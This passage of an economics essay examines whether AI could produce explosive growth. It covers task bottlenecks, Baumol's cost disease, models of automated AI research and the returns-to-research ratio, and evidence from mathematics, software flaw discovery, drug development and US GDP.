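Another reason to expect faster progress is that companies can aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a new idea in the model improves machines by the same proportion at every task. In reality, if nurses' wages rose tenfold, inventors would have far more reason to automate nursing. Past research also responded to high wages, so the historical rate of automation already includes some of this effect. Tasks that people still do after a century of rising wages may be the hardest to automate. But if a few human tasks took up most of GDP, the incentive to automate them would be stronger than it has ever been.

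Coey would also add digital workers to the model, as a separate kind of labour that investment can expand. The model already contains something similar, since capital can fully replace people at any task it can do. Digital workers would make the biggest difference if they could do tasks that earlier machines couldn't. If growth were held back by a shortage of people for physical work, such as lifting patients, even a billion digital workers without bodies would do little to raise it.

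Another objection is that, in the model, a better tool never makes a person better at a task and only increases the output of other tasks. If AI let a nurse give twice as much care of the same quality, it would loosen the bottleneck directly. One reply is to divide the job into smaller tasks, as Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to do for partly automated work. AI may write the notes and check the dosage, but if the patient needs ten minutes of conversation, the nurse still has to spend ten minutes talking. How much people and machines working together can raise growth then depends on how much of each job, like the conversation, AI can't shorten.

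*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain from automation also depends on whether the steps that AI can do are next to one another. AI might do twenty such steps in a row without a person, but if they were scattered through the job, someone would need to take over and check the work each time. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. A few human steps between automated ones could therefore reduce the gain disproportionately, though redesigning the job might move them.

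### Baumol's cost disease

The same bottleneck can arise from what people buy. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it ever did. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with other wages, or musicians will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and other services where productivity rises slowly.

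As goods become cheaper, people buy more of them, but not enough to keep their share of spending constant, so spending shifts towards whatever remains scarce. Factories have become extremely good at making refrigerators, for example, but few families want several, so they spend the savings on holidays, surgery or education.

This shift reduces measured growth, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its recent share of spending. Suppose people start by spending half their income on goods and half on personal services. Workers can move freely between the two industries, and σ between goods and services is 0.5. Productivity grows by 30 percent a year in goods and not at all in services.

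| Year | Goods' share of spending | Growth in real output over the next year | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13.5% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 21% | 5.4% | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 7% | 1.7% | 3.5 times |
| 30 | 2% | 0.5% | 3.8 times |

Goods production improves just as fast in year 30 as at the start, but hardly affects total growth because people spend so little on goods. Total output can never exceed four times its starting level. An economy could therefore grow more slowly than it does today even if productivity in one industry grew explosively.

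If statisticians valued everything at the prices of year 0, they would report growth of 14 percent in year 20, instead of the 1.7 percent they get with current prices. Current prices are a better guide to what people gain, because by then people have about 26 times as many goods as they started with and would give up very little to have more.

GDP also misses some gains. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's effect on health could matter more to people than its effect on output. If AI research gave people decades of extra healthy life, GDP would include the medical spending and any extra work, but not the value people place on the extra years themselves.

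The sooner people have enough of what machines can make, the more the cost disease would limit growth. World income per person is about a sixth of the US level, so billions of people would want many more goods before spending shifted heavily towards services. New products could also attract spending, and a country in an arms race might buy more weapons as they became cheaper. Because GDP includes investment, measured growth could also stay high if the owners of machines used most of their income to build more machines, even if consumers wanted few extra goods.

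People might also respond to higher productivity by working less. Average working hours have fallen as countries have become richer. If machines still depended on human labour, shorter hours would make GDP grow more slowly than productivity, although people would be choosing the extra leisure.

### Work that growth can do without

Some human work may not limit growth even if machines never take it over. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unlimited growth, from supplementary work, which is not. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit.

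Power generation is probably bottleneck work, because it is hard to imagine output growing without limit on a fixed supply of electricity unless each extra unit became ever more valuable. Live theatre may be supplementary work, because the rest of the economy could keep growing even if the number of performances stayed the same.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is a bottleneck because σ is below one. Under Restrepo's distinction, people could keep some jobs even though output no longer depends on them. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that dementia care and professional sport may stay human, but that a company that wants to build more factories and machines doesn't need either.

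It can be hard to tell whether a job is supplementary or a bottleneck. Human care, for example, is supplementary if consumers are happy to buy more machine-made goods while the supply of care stays fixed. But if consumers want little besides care once they have enough goods, care becomes a bottleneck through Baumol's cost disease.

Wages could help tell them apart, since pay should rise for bottleneck work that machines cannot do. Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that such bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any human task given enough computing power. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

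Bara questions whether physical work will follow this path, because controlling a robot may take far more computing than reasoning does. In an example where half of output depends on cognitive work and half on physical work, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines can take over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years but all the physical work only after 92. If physical work always needed people, labour would keep half of all income. But because σ is one in this example, output would still grow by about 10 percent a year, even with no improvement in physical work.

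The 92-year estimate depends on very rough inputs. Bara assumes that a physical task takes ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one, and that the workforce is only about 500,000 people. If computing power instead doubled every ten months, as the total capacity of Nvidia's chips has done recently, the wait for physical work would fall to about 22 years.

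## Models of automated research

If machines did all research while people kept most of their other jobs, the supply of ideas would no longer depend on population. Growth would probably speed up for at least a few decades. But the ceiling on growth would rise only if ideas did not get harder to find too quickly and research did not run short of other inputs, such as computers or experiments.

### The condition for AI software

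AI software is the clearest case of feedback, because better AI can do more of the research that improves AI. The equation for ideas from semi-endogenous growth theory shows when this makes progress accelerate. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much research each computer can do. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C, then research effort is A times C:

Ȧ = A^φ (A C)^λ

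Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g_A = C^λ A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above zero, that is, if λ/(1−φ) exceeds one. This ratio, which recent papers call r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above one, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of AI research, so the next doubling comes sooner.

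With the economy-wide values, λ = 1 and φ = −2, r is one third and the exponent is −2. Each doubling of software efficiency would cut the growth rate of efficiency by three-quarters, so the loop would fade quickly. Adding computers would keep progress going, and in the long run efficiency would grow half as fast as the stock of computers.

Software may be easier to improve than the economy as a whole. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates r for recent AI models and lists earlier estimates for other kinds of software. The last column below applies the equation above, with λ set to 1.

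| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Change in growth rate when efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 | | Down 75% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Down 13% |
| Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Up 5% |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Up 12% |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Up 15% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Up 39% |

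Most of the ranges for r include one, so the data cannot show whether the loop would accelerate or fade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the chance of acceleration at about even. If r were only just above one, the acceleration would make little practical difference. At an r of 1.07, software would have to become about 40,000 times as efficient before its growth rate doubled.

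A loop that fades can still produce a lot of progress first. Suppose software efficiency doubles every nine months, which is close to Tadepalli's baseline, and AI then multiplies research effort by ten. If r is 0.83, as in chess, progress starts to slow immediately, but a thousandfold gain in efficiency would still take only about 20 months, compared with seven and a half years at the earlier pace. There may be room for gains that large, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

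### Research tasks that still need people

The condition above assumes that AI does all the research. In a 2019 chapter on AI and growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones stressed that weak links make full automation necessary for explosive growth. Tadepalli applies their task-based model to AI research and derives an upper limit. If AI does a share α of research tasks in unlimited quantity, and people move to the remaining tasks, research effort can rise at most by a factor of:

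(1/(1−α))^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Limit if σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 134,000 times |

Suppose AI did 90 percent of research tasks throughout the economy, σ was 0.3, and r was one third. A 27-fold rise in research effort would eventually triple productivity, about as much as 55 years of growth at 2 percent. Growth would then fall back unless AI took over more of the remaining tasks.

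Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, analyses AI's effect on research using three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold research back. Jones uses them to measure the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much faster research goes when AI gets better. These returns can be small. Suppose a project has two stages that take equal time, and AI speeds up only one. Making that stage 10 times as fast makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast. Making it 100 times as fast makes the project just under twice as fast. AI that could also do part of the other stage would add much more.

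Tadepalli separates the same two kinds of improvement. AI becomes more efficient when it does more work per computer at tasks it can already do, and more capable when it learns tasks that only people could do before. With a fixed number of computers and researchers, research accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI research doesn't grow.

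For efficiency, r must exceed one, as before. For capability, each doubling of research effort must at least double the limit that human tasks impose. Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio at 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and so considers efficiency the more likely obstacle. In 200,000 simulations that allow for errors in the data, both ratios exceed one in 49 percent of runs, and only the efficiency ratio falls short in another 37 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, the usual name for AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way.

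The efficiency figure is uncertain because the four estimates behind it range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold improvement a year. The capability figure looks safer but depends on a bolder assumption. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli infers from the variation in length among 96 METR tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work people still do. After ten doublings, which would take less than four years at that pace, people would be doing about a ten-thousandth of the work. That is hard to believe for work such as choosing which questions to study, which is difficult to turn into a timed test.

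### Whether computing power would hold AI research back

AI research also needs computers for experiments. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, and a million extra AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on computing power and data may slow software progress. Tadepalli's model includes the computers that run AI researchers but not those used for experiments, which makes its results too favourable to acceleration. It also leaves out full automation and AI with better research judgement than any person, both of which would favour acceleration.

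As a rough calculation, suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, with a σ of one between them. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI researchers raises total research effort by only 41 percent. Progress then accelerates only if r is above two, which is higher than any central estimate in the table.

The same assumption would also lower the estimates of r. Tadepalli attributes past efficiency gains to research staff, whose number grew about 2.3-fold a year at leading AI companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power for the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. If computing power for experiments grew as fast, total research effort grew faster than the number of staff, and Tadepalli's estimate of r drops from 1.07 to about 0.8.

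The result would be even less favourable if thinking and experiments were poor substitutes. With a σ of 0.5 and equal contributions, unlimited thinking could at most double research effort. If σ were well above one, a shortage of experiments would hardly matter. Tadepalli reports that estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu range from no substitution to easy substitution. The historical record is a poor guide to σ because AI companies expanded their staff and computing power at the same time.

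People who expect rapid progress reply that more efficient software can reduce the compute that experiments need, which would bring the threshold for r back towards one. That works only if tests on small models are a reliable guide to large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones and analysing the results. This could greatly increase what researchers learn from each experiment, but further gains would shrink as the experiments approached the best possible design.

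AI companies could also buy more computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for more computing power and data. This is probably the most important reply for growth over decades. Progress would then no longer come from software alone, so its pace would depend on how fast companies could build chip factories and power stations.

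### Feedback between technologies

Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can accelerate it together. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. Software improves at r_s times the growth rate of research effort, and chips improve at r_h times that rate. Better software and better chips both increase the research that AI can do, so effort grows at the sum of the two rates of improvement. Progress therefore accelerates if r_s + r_h exceeds one. If r_s is 0.8, software progress would slow down on its own, but adding chips with an r_h of only 0.3 would raise the sum to 1.1 and make progress accelerate.

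Bloom and colleagues' data imply a ratio of about 5 for chips, far more than this requires. But that figure comes from decades when chip makers also built ever more expensive factories. If they had to build new factories before they could use better designs, the feedback loop would run much more slowly than one in software.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of industries. Research in one industry can make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to infinite output within six years. Tasks that still need people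 don't change this result if AI takes them over quickly enough.

The six-year figure is a much stronger claim than the general condition. It assumes that software research becomes fully automated, which never happens in Tadepalli's model, and that AI keeps taking over human tasks quickly.

Spending more on research as output grows is not enough by itself to sustain growth if research everywhere is as hard as the economy-wide estimate implies. Suppose people still do ordinary work, and better ideas double output. Society can then afford twice as many computers for research. If better software also makes each computer twice as productive, research effort quadruples. With r at one third, that raises ideas by only 59 percent, less than the initial doubling, so growth fades. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating research alone may not raise growth dramatically.

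### How fast a loop can turn

Models in which output becomes infinite at a definite date assume that improvements take effect continuously. In practice, AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this delay the "generation time". Output can become infinite by a definite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough.

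In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If each generation of AI instead took at least three months to develop, there could be at most four a year. Even if each were ten times as capable as the last, AI would improve at most 10,000-fold a year, which is extremely fast but finite.

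Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up while generation times fall, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off, perhaps because algorithms are close to their limits or training data has run out. AI might also stay weak in fields where computers can't check the answers, since much recent progress has relied on automatic scoring.

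This makes infinity a poor forecast, but it is much weaker evidence against rapid economic growth, because growth of 30 percent a year doesn't need generation times anywhere near zero. Ord notes that research running ten times as fast as now would produce a decade of progress every year even if it never accelerated further. Ord also shows that, without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether progress will explode. Even an accurate estimate of r today would therefore leave doubt about its value after AI had improved a thousandfold.

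### How much research could increase in each field

AI companies can improve software without laboratories, but research in many other fields requires them. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), led by the economists Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff, studies how AI could speed up each field, using about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. The study divides science into 7,262 tasks, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. If researchers made full use of current AI, it would do the work that now takes 27 to 52 percent of their hours, depending on the field, and research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double.

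The study also considers AI that could do all research work except physical tasks. Output would then rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). 新智元 gives the highest figure as 16-fold. If output rises in proportion to the time AI frees, people would still do about 6 percent of today's work in computer science and a quarter to a third in biology and chemistry.

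Anthropic sells the AI it studied, and its estimates describe what could happen if researchers used AI wherever it could help. Even so, they imply fairly modest gains for the whole economy if r is one third.

| Rise in research output | Eventual rise in income per person | Extra growth a year if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 26% | 0.8 points |
| 4-fold | 59% | 1.5 points |
| 16-fold | 152% | 3.1 points |

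Even the largest gain in the table would raise growth to about 5 percent a year for a generation, and then growth would fall back. Robots that did the laboratory work would remove the difference between biology and computer science. But growth would stay high only if research effort kept growing quickly.

Some theorists doubt that r is so low. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* cites an argument that firms replace products that have become too hard to improve. If so, research productivity could fall for each product without slowing the whole economy. If automated research expanded faster than the number of products, each product would get more research and growth could stay higher permanently.

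MacAskill and Moorhouse don't dispute that ideas get harder to find, but they reach much larger numbers. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort. In their conservative scenario, effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Some fields would hardly benefit from so much thinking, but they argue that rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for this.

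The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is their assumption about how well thinking can replace physical work. When they allow for laboratories and equipment, they give thinking a weight of 70 percent and set σ to one, so enough thinking can always make up for too few experiments. If σ is 0.5 and the amount of physical work stays fixed, even unlimited thinking raises research effort by a factor of only 3.3. Reaching a factor of 600 would require a σ above about 0.84. They expect AI to direct people, and later robots, to run many more experiments, which would relax this limit. Their forecast then depends on automating physical work as well as research.

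### From ideas to output

More discoveries raise GDP only when firms use them, and the steps between discovery and use have their own limits. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that physical work and institutions set the pace of research. Peer review alone can add years, and if reading papers and forming hypotheses take only 5 percent of a project's time, speeding them up helps very little.

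By speeding up thinking, AI already seems to have moved part of the bottleneck in research to testing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. The survey also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to check AI's work.

A fixed delay affects growth less than a lack of capacity does. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery instant, the drug arrives two years sooner. If AI also finds ten times as many good drugs, and hospitals can test them all, then after eight years patients get ten times as many new drugs each year. But if hospitals can run only as many trials as before, patients get more new drugs only if AI picks better candidates. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that delays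 would postpone rapid progress but not prevent it. A shortage of patients, laboratories or regulators' time, by contrast, could keep progress slow for as long as the shortage lasted.

Many ideas also require new equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. Delays of that length would not prevent rapid growth over decades. Replacing most of an economy's equipment would take longer, and would use workers and money that could otherwise go toward consumption.

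Firms may be even slower to reorganise. According to EconoTimes, Alex Imas and co-authors argue that AI which is good at individual tasks may change wages and prices only gradually. But once AI agents can coordinate well enough, how firms grow could change abruptly.

Software needs no clinical trials and few new factories, so ideas about software can reach users fastest. But if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, even free and unlimited software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, unless the software also did work in the rest of the economy.

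### Automating research or automating ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and a co-author argue that the largest gains will come from AI doing ordinary work. Besides reasoning, researchers use complicated software, interpret images, handle equipment and keep track of long projects, so AI that could do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. Since those jobs produce far more of today's output, automating them should add more value than automating research alone.

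Automating remote work and expanding research can raise output by similar amounts. Unlimited machine labour for the third of GDP that people could produce remotely would raise output by 50 to 100 percent if σ is 0.5, and a fourfold increase in research would raise it by 59 percent if r is one third. The gain from automation arrives as firms adopt the machines, while the gain from research takes decades. Broad automation could also raise the growth ceiling, because investment could then multiply the workforce.

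The main reply is that automating research could bring broad automation sooner. AI can do software research without a body, and it can often test the results quickly. AI companies already report that their systems speed up their research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an early surge of research to produce better robots, which could then build factories and more robots. Suppose robots able to do most physical work are 20 years of research away at today's pace. If AI made robotics research four times as productive, the wait would be about five years, plus the time for tests and factories. Most of the economic value would still come from the robots' ordinary work, as Erdil argues, but automated research would make that work possible about 15 years sooner.

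This reply holds only if AI can do most research long before it can do most other work. Erdil argues that AI will become able to do both at about the same time. That argument seems least convincing for software and mathematics, where researchers need no laboratory. It is stronger for robotics and biology, where research includes much of the physical work that AI would have to learn for other jobs.

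## What has happened where AI is already in use

In 2025 and 2026, AI took over whole steps of skilled work in a few fields. This partly tests the growth models, because output should rise sharply wherever AI replaced people who were the scarce input. That has happened in mathematics and in finding software flaws. Drug developers have gained much less, and the effect on the US economy as a whole is still small.

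### Mathematics

If AI can speed up research in any field, it should be able to do so in mathematics, because the work is nearly all thinking and needs no laboratory. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times the old record. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's AI, Claude.

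Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI results were counterexamples, which a fast search can sometimes find without much insight. The share was a quarter for human results over the past decade.

The count covers famous problems, and fame is only loosely related to importance. Famous problems also attract AI companies that want publicity, so the rest of mathematics may have sped up less. At the current pace, the 68 problems left on the list would run out in about 13 months. AI may be clearing a backlog of problems that a patient and very well-read solver could already have solved. For the rate of discovery to stay high, AI would also have to keep solving the new problems that mathematicians pose.

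OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results on 6 October gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model attempted about 4,000 open problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total per result was about $1,000 to $11,000, or at most around a month's pay for an American professor.

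In August, the evaluation group METR published *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which looked for changes in the pace of discovery in many fields. AI had helped solve only three problems from five well-known lists that year, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. Mathematicians were posting many more papers, with the monthly number in combinatorics rising from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries.

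Earlier progress is also hard to date. A website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years before (Quanta Magazine, 2026), so a sudden rise in the number marked solved can reflect better record-keeping. This affects djbinder's count less, since few people would overlook a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

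None of this has noticeably affected GDP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He has no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, though people may leave that job to AI as well. People still have to check that a formal statement means the same as the original problem and work out what a result is good for, but solving problems is no longer the bottleneck in much of mathematics.

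### Finding and fixing software flaws

METR found the sharpest acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, which attackers can use to break into computers. The last column of the table compares the pace in 2026 with the previous year's.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Change in annual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
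| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

People who disclosed flaws credited AI with finding about two-fifths of those in cURL, a ninth of those in Firefox and hardly any of those in Microsoft's products. Some of the increase may therefore come from people searching harder because they fear attackers who use AI, although finders don't always report how they found a flaw. The number of serious flaws found has generally risen less than the number of minor ones.

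Finding a software flaw improves security only after someone fixes it. In *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe charts flaws that let a stranger into a company's internet-facing systems without a login. Their number rose from about 126 a quarter in 2025 to 617 in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta have prevented mass attacks through the flaws in their products, but they spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year to do so. Elsewhere, slow repairs leave some flaws open to criminals and spies.

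In many organisations, the human bottleneck has moved from finding software flaws to fixing them. This may change, since AI can also write fixes. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew by 45 percent compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10 percent. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come months after a flaw is disclosed. Even if defenders do well, little of the benefit will appear in GDP, because GDP doesn't count the attacks they prevent.

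### AI development

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but their output has risen much less than that might suggest. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its coding tool helped to write 70 to 90 percent of the code in its teams. As engineers adopted the tool, each completed 67 percent more changes to the code per day. Engineers also have to decide what to build, review the results and wait for tests to run. If they only wrote code, having a tenth of it left to write would have let them produce ten times as much. More changes may not bring proportionally better software either.

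Outside measurements are mixed and already out of date. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on their own projects. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. In a follow-up that began later that year, returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38 percent less to 9 percent more. By then, many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work where AI helped most. The tools have improved greatly since, and the speed-up is probably larger now.

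Faster work on individual tasks may do little for overall progress. METR examined seven public records of algorithmic efficiency and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One record comes from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants and earlier researchers cut the training time about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software for more than a decade.

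Speeding up one step of a process can have a much smaller effect on the whole. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important operation in training its Gemini model 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. The operation must have taken only about 5 percent of the training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Further progress requires AI to find such gains in many parts of the process.

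Public records may be missing the most important progress. AI companies have good reasons to keep their best methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with developing advanced AI. OpenAI says one of its models supervised a training process that made its systems produce text over 15 percent more efficiently. METR thinks it quite plausible that discovery is accelerating inside the companies.

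AI models are improving quickly, but the cause is hard to isolate. Federal Reserve economists cite a 2026 estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2012 to 2023, when AI did little research, was only slightly lower. But the 131-day doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete is much shorter than the seven months METR first estimated for 2019 to 2025. AI's help with research may be one reason, but companies also spent far more on computers. The public evidence up to mid-2026 fits a moderate speed-up of AI research better than a tenfold one.

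### A drug discovered with AI

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein to target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate, and less than 30 months to start the first trial in people.

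The table compares rentosertib's schedule with typical times from a widely used 2010 study of drug development by Steven Paul and colleagues. The future part of the schedule is based on an estimate by the trial's lead investigator, who expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

| Stage | Typical drug | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| From target to first trial in people | 5.5 years | Under 2.5 years |
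| From first trial to approval | 8 years | 7.5 to 8.5 years, if approved |
| Total | 13.5 years | 10 to 11 years |

AI seems to have saved about three years in developing the drug rentosertib, all of them before the trials began. Even if AI had made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still have needed about eight years of testing and review. It had its first full safety trial in 2022 and reached Phase 3, the large trials that regulators normally require for approval, in September 2026. Doctors have to find enough patients with a fairly rare disease, then treat them for months to see whether their lungs decline more slowly, and faster computers do not shorten those months of treatment.

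The evidence that rentosertib works is still thin. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 patients received the highest dose.

AI could help more by choosing better drugs than by finding them sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so raising the success rate to two in ten would double the number of medicines from the same number of trials. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase, well above the usual rate. About 40 percent, no better than usual, passed the second phase, where researchers first test whether a drug works. Few drugs had reached that phase, so the 40 percent figure could easily change. The evidence so far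 suggests that AI makes better molecules but has not solved the harder problem of choosing which proteins to target.

### Growth from building AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies add to output when they build data centres, just as they would by building hotels. Productivity also rises if people then use AI to produce more with the same inputs, and only this second effect bears on the growth ceiling. The construction effect has been larger and easier to see so far, but it lasts only while construction keeps expanding.

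The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the US Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, 1.3 percentage points above its earlier trend. This extra spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because US companies import about three-quarters of what it buys. Share prices also rose with the boom, which made households richer and more willing to spend. Including this, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

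These effects on the level of output have built up since mid-2024, adding between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Furman calculates that if spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, the effect of the data centres alone will rise to 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 and then stop growing. If the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower the following year.

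The boom has also displaced other activity. By Furman's figures, other private investment has fallen 0.7 percentage points since 2023–24, to 16.1 percent of GDP, and spending on new factories fell 22 percent in the past year. The US economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand from data centres raised interest rates and made other projects less attractive.

Several estimates are higher, partly because they measure different things. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Furman said at the time that this didn't mean growth would have almost stopped without that investment, because lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, put the effect at about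 0.5 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, counting software and research as well as buildings and equipment.

The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that official statistics miss some of the five largest builders' spending. Counting all of it would make GDP about 0.4 percent higher than reported and raise the boom's total effect to about 0.6 percent. Furman also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses to change. But even doubling the estimate would put the effect at no more than about half a percentage point of growth a year.

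### Growth from using AI

The most careful recent overview of AI's other effects is a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that businesses are adopting AI quickly, but most still use it lightly or not at all. Prices of memory chips and other things data centres need have risen enough to raise overall inflation. AI's effects on employment look small and mixed, and its effects on productivity look small. Carollo and colleagues think large, lasting productivity gains are likely later. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so we can learn little from it about the most recent models.

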